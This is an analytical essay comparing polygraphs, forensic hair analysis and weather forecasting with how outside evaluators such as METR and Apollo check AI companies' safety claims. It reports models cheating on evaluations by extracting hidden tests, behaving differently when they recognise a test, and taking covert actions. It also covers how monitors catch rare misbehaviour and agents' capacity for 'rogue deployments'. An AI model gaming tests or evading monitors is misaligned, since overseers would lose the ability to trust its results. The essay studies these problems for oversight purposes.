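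The council illustrated the problem with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, including ten spies. It generously assumed that the test would rate a randomly chosen spy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent employee nine times out of ten. The agency can choose how suspicious a chart must look before someone fails.

| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent employees who fail | Chance that a person who fails is a spy |
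|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | about 1 in 200 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 | about 1 in 20 |

Even the sensitive setting provides some evidence. It fails 80% of spies and 16% of innocent employees, a likelihood ratio of 5. If detectives thought a suspect was as likely to be guilty as innocent, a failed test with that ratio would raise the probability of guilt to 83%. But when only one employee in a thousand is a spy, a failed test raises the odds that an employee is a spy to only about 1 to 200. Doctors who screen for rare diseases have the same difficulty, but they usually have a more accurate follow-up test, which polygraph examiners lack.

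The council concluded that the test was too inaccurate to justify relying on it to screen employees. Congress told the Energy Department to revise its programme in light of the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed both expanding the programme and ending it as options.

Agencies have reasons to keep the polygraph that don't depend on its accuracy. People who believe in the machine may confess, behave more carefully or decide not to apply for a sensitive job. The National Research Council thought these effects were probably real, and a confession can expose a genuine breach. But the council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is one.

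Confessions also make the test look better than it is. When a guilty employee fails and confesses, the examiner sees the test succeed. When a spy passes, usually nobody finds out, and an innocent employee who fails and denies everything looks like a guilty one who won't confess. Federal agencies did not collect data that could reveal these mistakes. They had not settled whether the test was supposed to catch major security violators or to produce admissions of any violation, however minor. An agency that values confessions has some reason not to investigate the test's accuracy, because people would stop fearing the machine if they learned that it didn't work.

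According to the council, polygraph research had "not progressed over time in the manner of a typical scientific field" after almost a century, even though many agencies had long used the polygraph.

### Hair under the microscope

A forensic hair examiner compares a hair from a crime scene with a suspect's hair under a microscope, looking at features such as colour, thickness and the pattern of pigment. The German pathologist Rudolf Virchow reported the first case involving human hair in 1861, and investigators have used the method since the late 1800s, according to the US Department of Justice. The method can help to rule out a suspect, but it can't show that a hair came from one particular person, because different people's hairs can look alike and nobody has a database of how common each combination of features is.

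For most of this time, examiners had no good way to find out when they were wrong. In Retro Report's *Flawed evidence*, Max Houck said of the risk of error, "We never really knew what that chance was." That changed when laboratories learned to test the mitochondrial DNA in hair. Houck and Bruce Budowle used the test to check comparisons on hairs submitted to the FBI between 1996 and 2000. Examiners had found 80 associations under the microscope, and the DNA ruled out nine of them, or 11%, according to NIST's *RDT&E IWG Hair Analysis Questions*.

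The true share of false associations may have been higher, since maternal relatives and some unrelated people have the same mitochondrial DNA. The 11% also depends on how good the police were at choosing suspects. If fewer suspects had been guilty, a larger share of the associations would have been false, for the same reason that most people who fail a screening polygraph are innocent.

Outside criticism came in 2009, in a National Academies review that Congress had commissioned. The reviewers found few published studies establishing the reliability of many forensic methods (National Academies, *Badly fragmented forensic science system needs overhaul*, 2009) and no evidence that hair analysis could reliably identify a specific person (Scientific American, *Forensics labs mostly using unproved science, report says*).

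The Justice Department and the FBI began reviewing old cases in 2012, after courts exonerated three men whom FBI hair examiners had helped convict. They worked with the Innocence Project, which tries to free wrongly convicted people, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). The partners published early results in NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015). By March 2015 the FBI had reviewed about 500 of nearly 3,000 cases. In 268 of them, an examiner's trial testimony had incriminated the defendant, and in 257 of those (96%) the testimony contained errors. Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made such errors in court or in laboratory reports.

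In some cases examiners had claimed or implied that a hair could have come only from the defendant, and in others they had attached a probability to the match, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis* (2017). The 96% therefore measures how often examiners overstated their evidence, not how often they matched the wrong hair or helped to convict an innocent person. At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, and nine of them had already been executed. The Innocence Project counted faulty hair evidence in 74 of the 329 convictions that DNA had overturned.

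The widespread use of hair comparison added little support for the method beyond the FBI's own opinion. FBI examiners had testified in 41 states, and hundreds of state and local examiners used the method too, but the FBI had trained the state and local examiners in two-week courses over 25 years, using some of the same flawed language. Convictions also did little to confirm the method, because the testimony had helped to produce them.

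In 2016 President Barack Obama's science advisers called for a direct test of such methods. Researchers would give examiners samples whose origin only the researchers knew, and count the mistakes. The advisers recommended that prosecutors stop using several methods that lacked this validation, including hair analysis, and that federal judges exclude them. Obama's attorney general, Loretta Lynch, said the Justice Department "will not be adopting the recommendations", according to the National Association of Attorneys General.

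The National District Attorneys Association (2016), the largest organisation of American prosecutors, accused the advisers of bias. It had a fair point about independence, because Eric Lander, who led their work, sat on the Innocence Project's board. It also cited firearms studies in which examiners had to match bullets to gun barrels made one after another. The correct answers in such studies are known, but the advisers objected that examiners could work some of them out by elimination, which would make the test easier than real casework and so a poor guide to how well examiners do it.

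The association's legal argument was weaker. The association claimed that these methods count as "technical" or "specialized" knowledge, which needs a reliable basis in practitioners' knowledge and experience but not proof of scientific validity. An examiner learns very little about her accuracy from experience if nobody tells her when she is wrong. The association's detailed defence also concerned DNA mixtures, firearms and bite marks, not hair.

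### From ENIAC to a useful forecast

In March 1950 five meteorologists went to an army laboratory in Maryland to use ENIAC, a 30-ton computer. *The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch, 2008) describes how they worked for 33 days and nights to produce four forecasts from weather data recorded in early 1949. Each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute, which was barely fast enough to keep up with the weather.

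The meteorologists treated the atmosphere as a single layer and began with a map of air flow about 5.5 kilometres up. At each point of a coarse grid, the computer calculated how strongly the air was rotating, including the Earth's rotation. It then worked out how the wind would carry that rotation along, calculated a new map, and repeated the process in steps of one to three hours. Few meteorologists expected such a simple method to work. The group called one of its four forecasts "uniformly poor".

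Lynch later reconstructed the forecasts and compared them with the simplest alternative, a forecast that nothing would change. One of his measures was the S1 score, which American forecasters had used on their own work since 1947. It compares the forecast and observed differences in pressure between neighbouring places:

S1 = 100 × (sum of the errors in these differences) / (sum of the forecast or observed differences, whichever is larger)

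Suppose the actual pressure difference is 8 units between one pair of places and 4 between another, and the forecast gave 6 and 5. The errors are 2 and 1, which add up to 3. The larger of the actual and forecast values for each pair are 8 and 5, which add up to 13. The score is 3 as a percentage of 13, or about 23, and a perfect forecast would score zero.

By this measure, all four ENIAC forecasts beat the assumption of no change, one by a single point and the others by 11 to 17 points. Their average error in the height of the pressure surface, however, was clearly lower than that of the no-change assumption in one case, clearly higher in another, and about the same in the other two. The experiment was promising, but it didn't show that computers could forecast better than people.

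The US Weather Bureau, Air Force and Navy nonetheless set up a joint forecasting unit in 1954. It issued its first operational forecast on 6 May 1955, some months after Sweden's (White, Yang and Tallapragada, 2018, *The Development and Success of NCEP's Global Forecast System*). The unit's three-layer model was of very little use to forecasters. After nearly a year, its forecasts for the middle of the atmosphere were about as good as the best human ones, and those near the ground were worse. The unit tried a two-layer model, which also failed, and then a single-layer model like the one run on ENIAC. That model failed at first too, but its faults were easier to find because it was simpler, and by 1958 it was improving the forecasts significantly.

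An observer in 1955 would have had good reason to discount this adoption. The Navy had paid for the research behind the ENIAC forecasts, and Jule Charney, who led that research, had also developed the unit's first model. The adopters were therefore about as closely tied to the researchers as the organisations that took up alignment research after 2022. What made the method credible was its later record, which Hirano, in *The Limited-Area Fine-Mesh Model 36-Hour S1 Score Record*, sets out year by year:

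| Year | S1 score at sea level | S1 score at about 5.5 km |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 65.3 | not available |
| 1958 | 64.9 | 50.0 |
| 1968 | 53.8 | 41.6 |
| 1978 | 50.5 | 32.5 |
| 1988 | 37.4 | 23.8 |
| 1993 | 34.4 | 20.9 |

The sea-level scores barely changed in the first decade, so readers could see that the computers had not yet helped much there. The scores aren't perfectly comparable over time, because those until early 1975 are for 30-hour forecast maps that people drew, increasingly with help from models, and those from late 1975 are for 36-hour forecasts from the models alone. But the change made the task harder, and the scores still improved.

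The forecasters also published disappointing results. In *Numerical Weather Prediction*, Shuman (1977), who worked at the government's forecasting centre, reported that skill in predicting air circulation had doubled in 20 years, but that forecasts of rainfall amounts, which mattered more to the public, had hardly improved in 15. By 2018, according to White and colleagues, 36-hour forecasts were better than what meteorologists in 1954 had considered perfect.

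### What the scores made possible

The clearest difference between the cases is that weather forecasts were regularly checked against what happened. Forecasters learned within days whether they had been wrong, and thousands of such results showed which models to keep. Polygraph examiners rarely learned whether someone they had passed was a spy, and hair examiners had no reliable way to check their conclusions for more than a century.

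It can't be the whole explanation, because meteorologists also had well-understood physical laws and, by 1977, computers more than 500 times as fast as their first. Scoring can't make a method accurate if the signal it relies on is weak. The National Research Council expected only modest improvements in the polygraph even with more investment, because the bodily responses it measures are inherently ambiguous. Better records might only have exposed the polygraph's failings sooner, as the rainfall scores did for forecasters, but that would have been enough to warn Congress in 1999.

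The users' incentives also differed. A pilot gains nothing from a confident but wrong forecast, whereas a prosecutor can win a case with a confident but wrong hair match, and an interrogator can get a confession from someone who mistakenly trusts the lie detector. These incentives may help explain why the government did not begin its review until 2012, after the exonerations, even though the FBI's laboratory had DNA evidence of false associations by 2002.

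The weather service, by contrast, evaluated its own forecasts, a practice the British taskforce considered unacceptable for AI companies. This did little harm because anyone with a barometer could check the forecasts. Who does the evaluating matters much more when outsiders can't see what actually happened.

### Which claims about AI get a score

Researchers can score many claims about current models in much the same way. For example, they have planted loopholes in games and counted how often models used them.

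But models, unlike the weather, can behave differently when they recognise a test. They are more like people taking a polygraph, who may be able to control the responses it measures. A model's good score may therefore show how it behaves when tested rather than in normal use. Evaluators can reduce this problem by making tests resemble ordinary tasks, though a more capable model may be better at spotting the difference.

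Monitoring for rare misbehaviour has the same arithmetic as screening for spies. If one agent task in 1,000 involves a serious violation and the monitor is as accurate as the council's hypothetical polygraph, a company that wanted to catch 80% of the violations would have to investigate about 200 tasks for each violation it found. AI companies do have a follow-up test, since they can read the full log of a suspicious task, and they can plant known violations more easily than an agency can plant spies.

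The council worried most that officials would trust the polygraph too much and relax other precautions. A company could make the same mistake with a model that passes its alignment tests, for example by giving it wider access to the internet.

Claims about AI systems that people cannot check can't be tested the way a forecast is tested against the next day's weather. Researchers could still work toward such claims gradually. Forecasters roughly doubled the useful range of their circulation forecasts, from about three days to six, and could score each extra day. Similarly, alignment researchers could predict, before each new model is trained, how well a method will work on it and where the model will cheat, then publish the results. But they could add to this record only while people could still judge the models' outputs.

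The predictions would also need to be more accurate than a simple rule, such as assuming that the next model will behave like the last one. It isn't clear that researchers could do this yet, since a model's rate of cheating in one test environment does not even predict its rate in another.

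## Outside evaluators and who pays them

Very few people outside a frontier company can check what it reports about its own models. If no outsider can discover and publish a method's failures, the company's continued use of that method shows little more than that the company is satisfied with it. A small group of outside evaluators now tries to check these reports. The value of their work depends on what the companies let them see, what they can publish and who pays them.

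An evaluator with a customer's access can only ask a finished model questions and watch what it does. To look for hidden intentions, she also needs its raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. To judge whether a company would notice misbehaviour by its own agents, she needs access to the company's monitoring systems and time to attack them. In March 2026 an employee of METR, the non-profit that first proposed safety frameworks, reported on three weeks spent attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. According to METR's *Updates*, the attacks exposed several new vulnerabilities. An outsider can find failures of this kind only with the company's cooperation.

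### A model that cheated on its evaluation

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer restrictions. It also supplied raw chains of thought and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR gave the model software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person needs. In simplified form, the calculation assumes that

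P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 11.3 hours and *b* is 1, the model completes 92% of one-hour tasks and 22% of forty-hour tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests, and in another it found hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these cheating attempts.

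| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the tests' reliable range |

This is good outside evidence that models cheat on evaluations, because METR was trying to measure something else and the cheating spoiled the measurement. The evidence about the model's abilities was much weaker, since METR considered none of the three estimates robust. METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores from OpenAI.

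METR also found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. The model had misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI had detected and shared incidents, so METR thought OpenAI would probably notice worse tendencies too. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry that it had learned to evade detection. Both inferences are reasonable, but together they mean that no result on this kind of test would clearly count in a model's favour. The reassurance is also limited, because a model that cheats openly on small things could still hide more serious misbehaviour. METR acknowledged that testing a model before release can't settle the matter, and that evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

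### The right to publish bad news

OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account of this evaluation. Both sides understood that the staff were checking for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight". Evaluators had even fewer rights in 2023. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes the early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, with METR having no right to tell outsiders what it had found.

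The terms were better by early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and none could veto the report. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust against efforts to stop it. However, any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor very relevant, and acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement calls.

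If evaluators can leave silently, favourable reports can become less informative even when every published report is honest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evaluator gives a clean report with probability 0.9 if a safeguard works and 0.2 if it doesn't. A clean report is then 4.5 times as likely if the safeguard works. If a company engages three evaluators, who err independently, and only clean reports are published, the public will see at least one clean report 99.9% of the time if the safeguard works and 49% of the time if it doesn't. The ratio drops to about 2. Readers could correct for this if they knew how many evaluations had started.

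METR has nevertheless published criticism that an evaluator seeking only to please Anthropic would have left out. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The reviewers criticised the sample size and wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had cited, and noticed that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. They concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion, but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

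In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed a later report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), under an agreement that let Anthropic veto or redact their review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal report. That month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access".

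METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the uses and limits of this access. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence.

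The access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders would probably not have learned this without METR, though they have to trust its judgement on much of the evidence.

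### Where METR and Apollo get their money

Beth Barnes, METR's co-founder (Filan, 2024, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*), previously worked at OpenAI. Transformer reports that several of METR's researchers also came from frontier companies, and that METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving and other organisations close to effective altruism. These backgrounds help METR understand the companies' systems, but they also make it part of the network whose claims it checks.

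METR takes no money from AI companies, but they give it significant free use of their models. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes the initiative as supporting both METR and RAND. METR also lists Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the British AI Security Institute among its donors, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. The field's original funders are less prominent than one might expect, but some money comes on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the field's second-largest funder before 2022. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, seven times the annual budget of the American government's testing centre.

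METR has made its rules on donations stricter. Barnes once posted that METR would accept money from individual company employees, other than senior decision-makers, if this made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses donations from any employee of a frontier company. This will probably cost METR far more than it would have a few years ago, because Anthropic's employees have pledged billions of dollars in shares to charity.

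METR refuses the companies' money but still needs their cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since March 2023, and companies took part in 12 of them. The other three covered models that anyone can download, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. METR's most informative work on closed models has depended on the companies' permission.

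Apollo Research, a smaller evaluator founded in 2023, concentrates on scheming. Open Philanthropy was an early funder. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI published a joint study of a training method meant to stop models from acting covertly. OpenAI trained its o3 and o4-mini models to consider a set of rules against deception before acting, and the researchers tested them in more than 180 simulated situations. The rate of covert actions by o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%.

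This evidence for a present method may be less conclusive than it looks, because the trained models' outputs also referred more often to being tested. When the researchers altered the models' apparent awareness of being tested, the rate of covert actions changed too, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. Apollo deserves credit for publishing a result that weakened its own headline figure. But Apollo was a partner in the research rather than an auditor of it, and only OpenAI could train these models, so another group would have needed OpenAI's help to repeat the experiment.

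### Is the pool of evaluators shrinking?

Frontier companies can pay researchers more than almost any other employer can. Barnes wrote that rising pay at AI companies made METR's recruiting depend more on its fundraising. METR's *Careers* page now advertises base salaries competitive with those at top companies, but as a non-profit it has no shares to offer. Universities pay much less. According to Transformer, the average stipend for a computer science doctoral student is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

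Researchers who join a company also lose some control over what they publish. A former OpenAI employee described its review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who looked for unflattering implications. Most of their comments were about appearances rather than rigour, and researchers avoided projects they expected to have trouble publishing. This affects what outsiders learn even if the number of researchers stays the same.

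The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024 is weaker evidence that the pool of outside evaluators is shrinking, because the team's members worked for OpenAI. Still, no outside group has had comparable access to frontier models or been promised as much computing power.

People leave companies for outside organisations too. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, and the economist Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR. The 2025 headcount includes 25 safety organisations founded in 2024, not counting MIRI's new advocacy work. Fifteen of them do technical work and have about 83 staff in total, just over half of them at Goodfire and Transluce. None of the fifteen is listed mainly as an evaluator, though some test models. The three main evaluators in the headcount, the AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo, all date from 2023 and had about 100 technical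 staff in total.

Universities have also become more interested in AI safety. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, told Transformer that safety was a "super, super hot topic" in computer science and that there was no shortage of students. Applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Together with grants such as those from the Alignment Project, this makes it hard to argue that fewer outsiders are working on safety. Universities can't afford to train frontier models. They don't need to train a model to evaluate it, but they do need access to it, which student interest does not provide.

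The more important number is how many evaluators depend on neither the companies nor the original patrons. Some apparently separate organisations have the same donor. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks, lists in *Funders* at least $34.6 million from Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath, one of Epoch's best-known tests. Epoch disclosed this funding only in December 2024, after many of the mathematicians had written problems for the test.

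| Evaluator | Who pays | Access | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Many donors, some public money | Deep access at Anthropic, by agreement elsewhere | Company permission and free model use, some money from the original patrons' circle |
| Apollo Research | Philanthropy, including early Open Philanthropy grants | By agreement with companies | Company permission, original patrons |
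| Redwood Research | Philanthropy, including Open Philanthropy | Tested OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 | Company permission, original patrons |
| Epoch AI | Mainly Coefficient Giving | Mostly released models | Original patrons |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Voluntary access before release | Company permission, some staff from companies |
| US testing centre | American government | Agreements with companies | Company cooperation, White House control |
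| Accenture | Its clients | Evaluator for Anthropic | Business partnership with Anthropic |

Every evaluator in the table that has early access to frontier models depends on a company's cooperation to get it. The government institutes come closest to financial independence. More people are doing outside research, but perhaps almost none of them could publish an unwelcome finding about an unreleased model without needing something from its developer.

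### What company money can safely buy

OpenAI argued for funding outside researchers in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced its $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project. It wrote that today's dominant methods might not keep working as AI becomes more capable, which would make "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" by outsiders especially important. OpenAI said its own researchers were best placed to do work that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing power, while outsiders could explore ideas that fit no company's plans.

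This division of labour makes sense for finding new methods. If every research team makes the same assumption, one mistake can mislead all of them, so a company benefits from funding people who make different assumptions. OpenAI stated that its money did not influence how the Alignment Project chose its grantees. But the company can decline to pay for another round, and researchers who hope for one might hesitate to criticise OpenAI.

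Company money is less of a problem for exploratory research than for evaluation. An economist who develops a new theory of incentives for AI systems rarely has to embarrass OpenAI to succeed, and other economists can check her proof. An evaluator may have to report that OpenAI's monitoring doesn't work, using evidence that nobody else can see. The proposed division of labour would keep work that needs frontier models mainly inside the companies, although outsiders need those models to check the companies' claims.

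### Lessons from company accounts

Companies usually pay the firms that audit their accounts, so this arrangement need not make an audit worthless, but it does create a conflict of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved accounts that concealed much of its debt.

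Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created a public board to inspect audit firms, banned the firms from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, and required the lead partner on each audit to change every five years. An American listed company that changes its auditor must also announce the change and disclose any recent disagreements with the old auditor, whereas a company could have left METR's pilot without the public knowing. Such rules don't catch every fraud. In Germany, EY approved the accounts of the payments company Wirecard for years before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020.

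An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are chosen and paid can make their reports much more accurate. Factories there normally picked and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them a fixed fee from a common fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Still, governments could use the same arrangement for AI by making companies pay into a fund and letting a public body choose the evaluators.

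The comparison has an important limit, because a pollution auditor measures something definite and a financial auditor has detailed accounting rules to apply. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature given the state of the science. She argues that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape control. An audit could therefore give official approval to a guess. If she is right, publishing more of the evidence should come before certifying anyone, which makes Anthropic's redactions particularly unfortunate.

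### Proposed standards and the coming auditors

Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to develop standards for auditing frontier companies, though it does not plan to conduct audits itself. AVERI has proposed four levels of assurance, ranging from limited outside tests to evidence strong enough for rival governments to rely on in a treaty. Readers could at least use such a scale to distinguish a brief test of a finished model from months of access to a company's systems.

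In July 2026, Navaie proposed eight principles as standards for the research itself. One is that researchers should commission at least one independent, hostile attempt to replicate any major safety claim. Researchers would also have to name their funders and disclose any access to models that someone repeating the work would lack. Where publishing everything would be dangerous or reveal trade secrets, they would list what they had withheld, explain why and describe how a reviewer could see it. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have kept its evidence from rivals, but it would have needed to give other qualified reviewers a way to examine it.

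Navaie tried the proposal's scoring system on eight alignment papers. Agreement between scorers was 0.79, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that people can apply the rules fairly consistently, though not that following them makes research more reliable. In the separate pilot of ten papers, all four on adversarial testing or robustness reported worst-case results, and none of the six on RLHF or interpretability did. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that worst-case reporting, a useful practice in some parts of the field, has not yet spread to work on RLHF, the field's most widely adopted method. Navaie recognises that researchers who adopt the code on their own could be at a disadvantage, so funders and publishers would probably have to require it.

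Neither set of standards would require a company to give evaluators access. The European Union's AI Act goes further and allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to help. A legal right like this would protect an evaluator from losing access after an unwelcome report. But companies are reasonably concerned about security. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. Governments that require deeper access would also have to pay for better protection.

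Six companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under their accord with the White House. METR is an obvious candidate, since it has already assessed four of them: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But it lists only 25 technical staff, or about four per company if they did nothing else. It also does not accept payment for this work, so if it kept that rule, charitable donors would be paying to audit some of the richest companies in the world.

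Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consulting firm, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Accenture has had a partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 to help businesses use Claude. Congress tried to remove a similar conflict from accounting in 2002. The large accounting firms have more staff and established rules on independence, but they would have to recruit AI specialists from the same small pool as everyone else.
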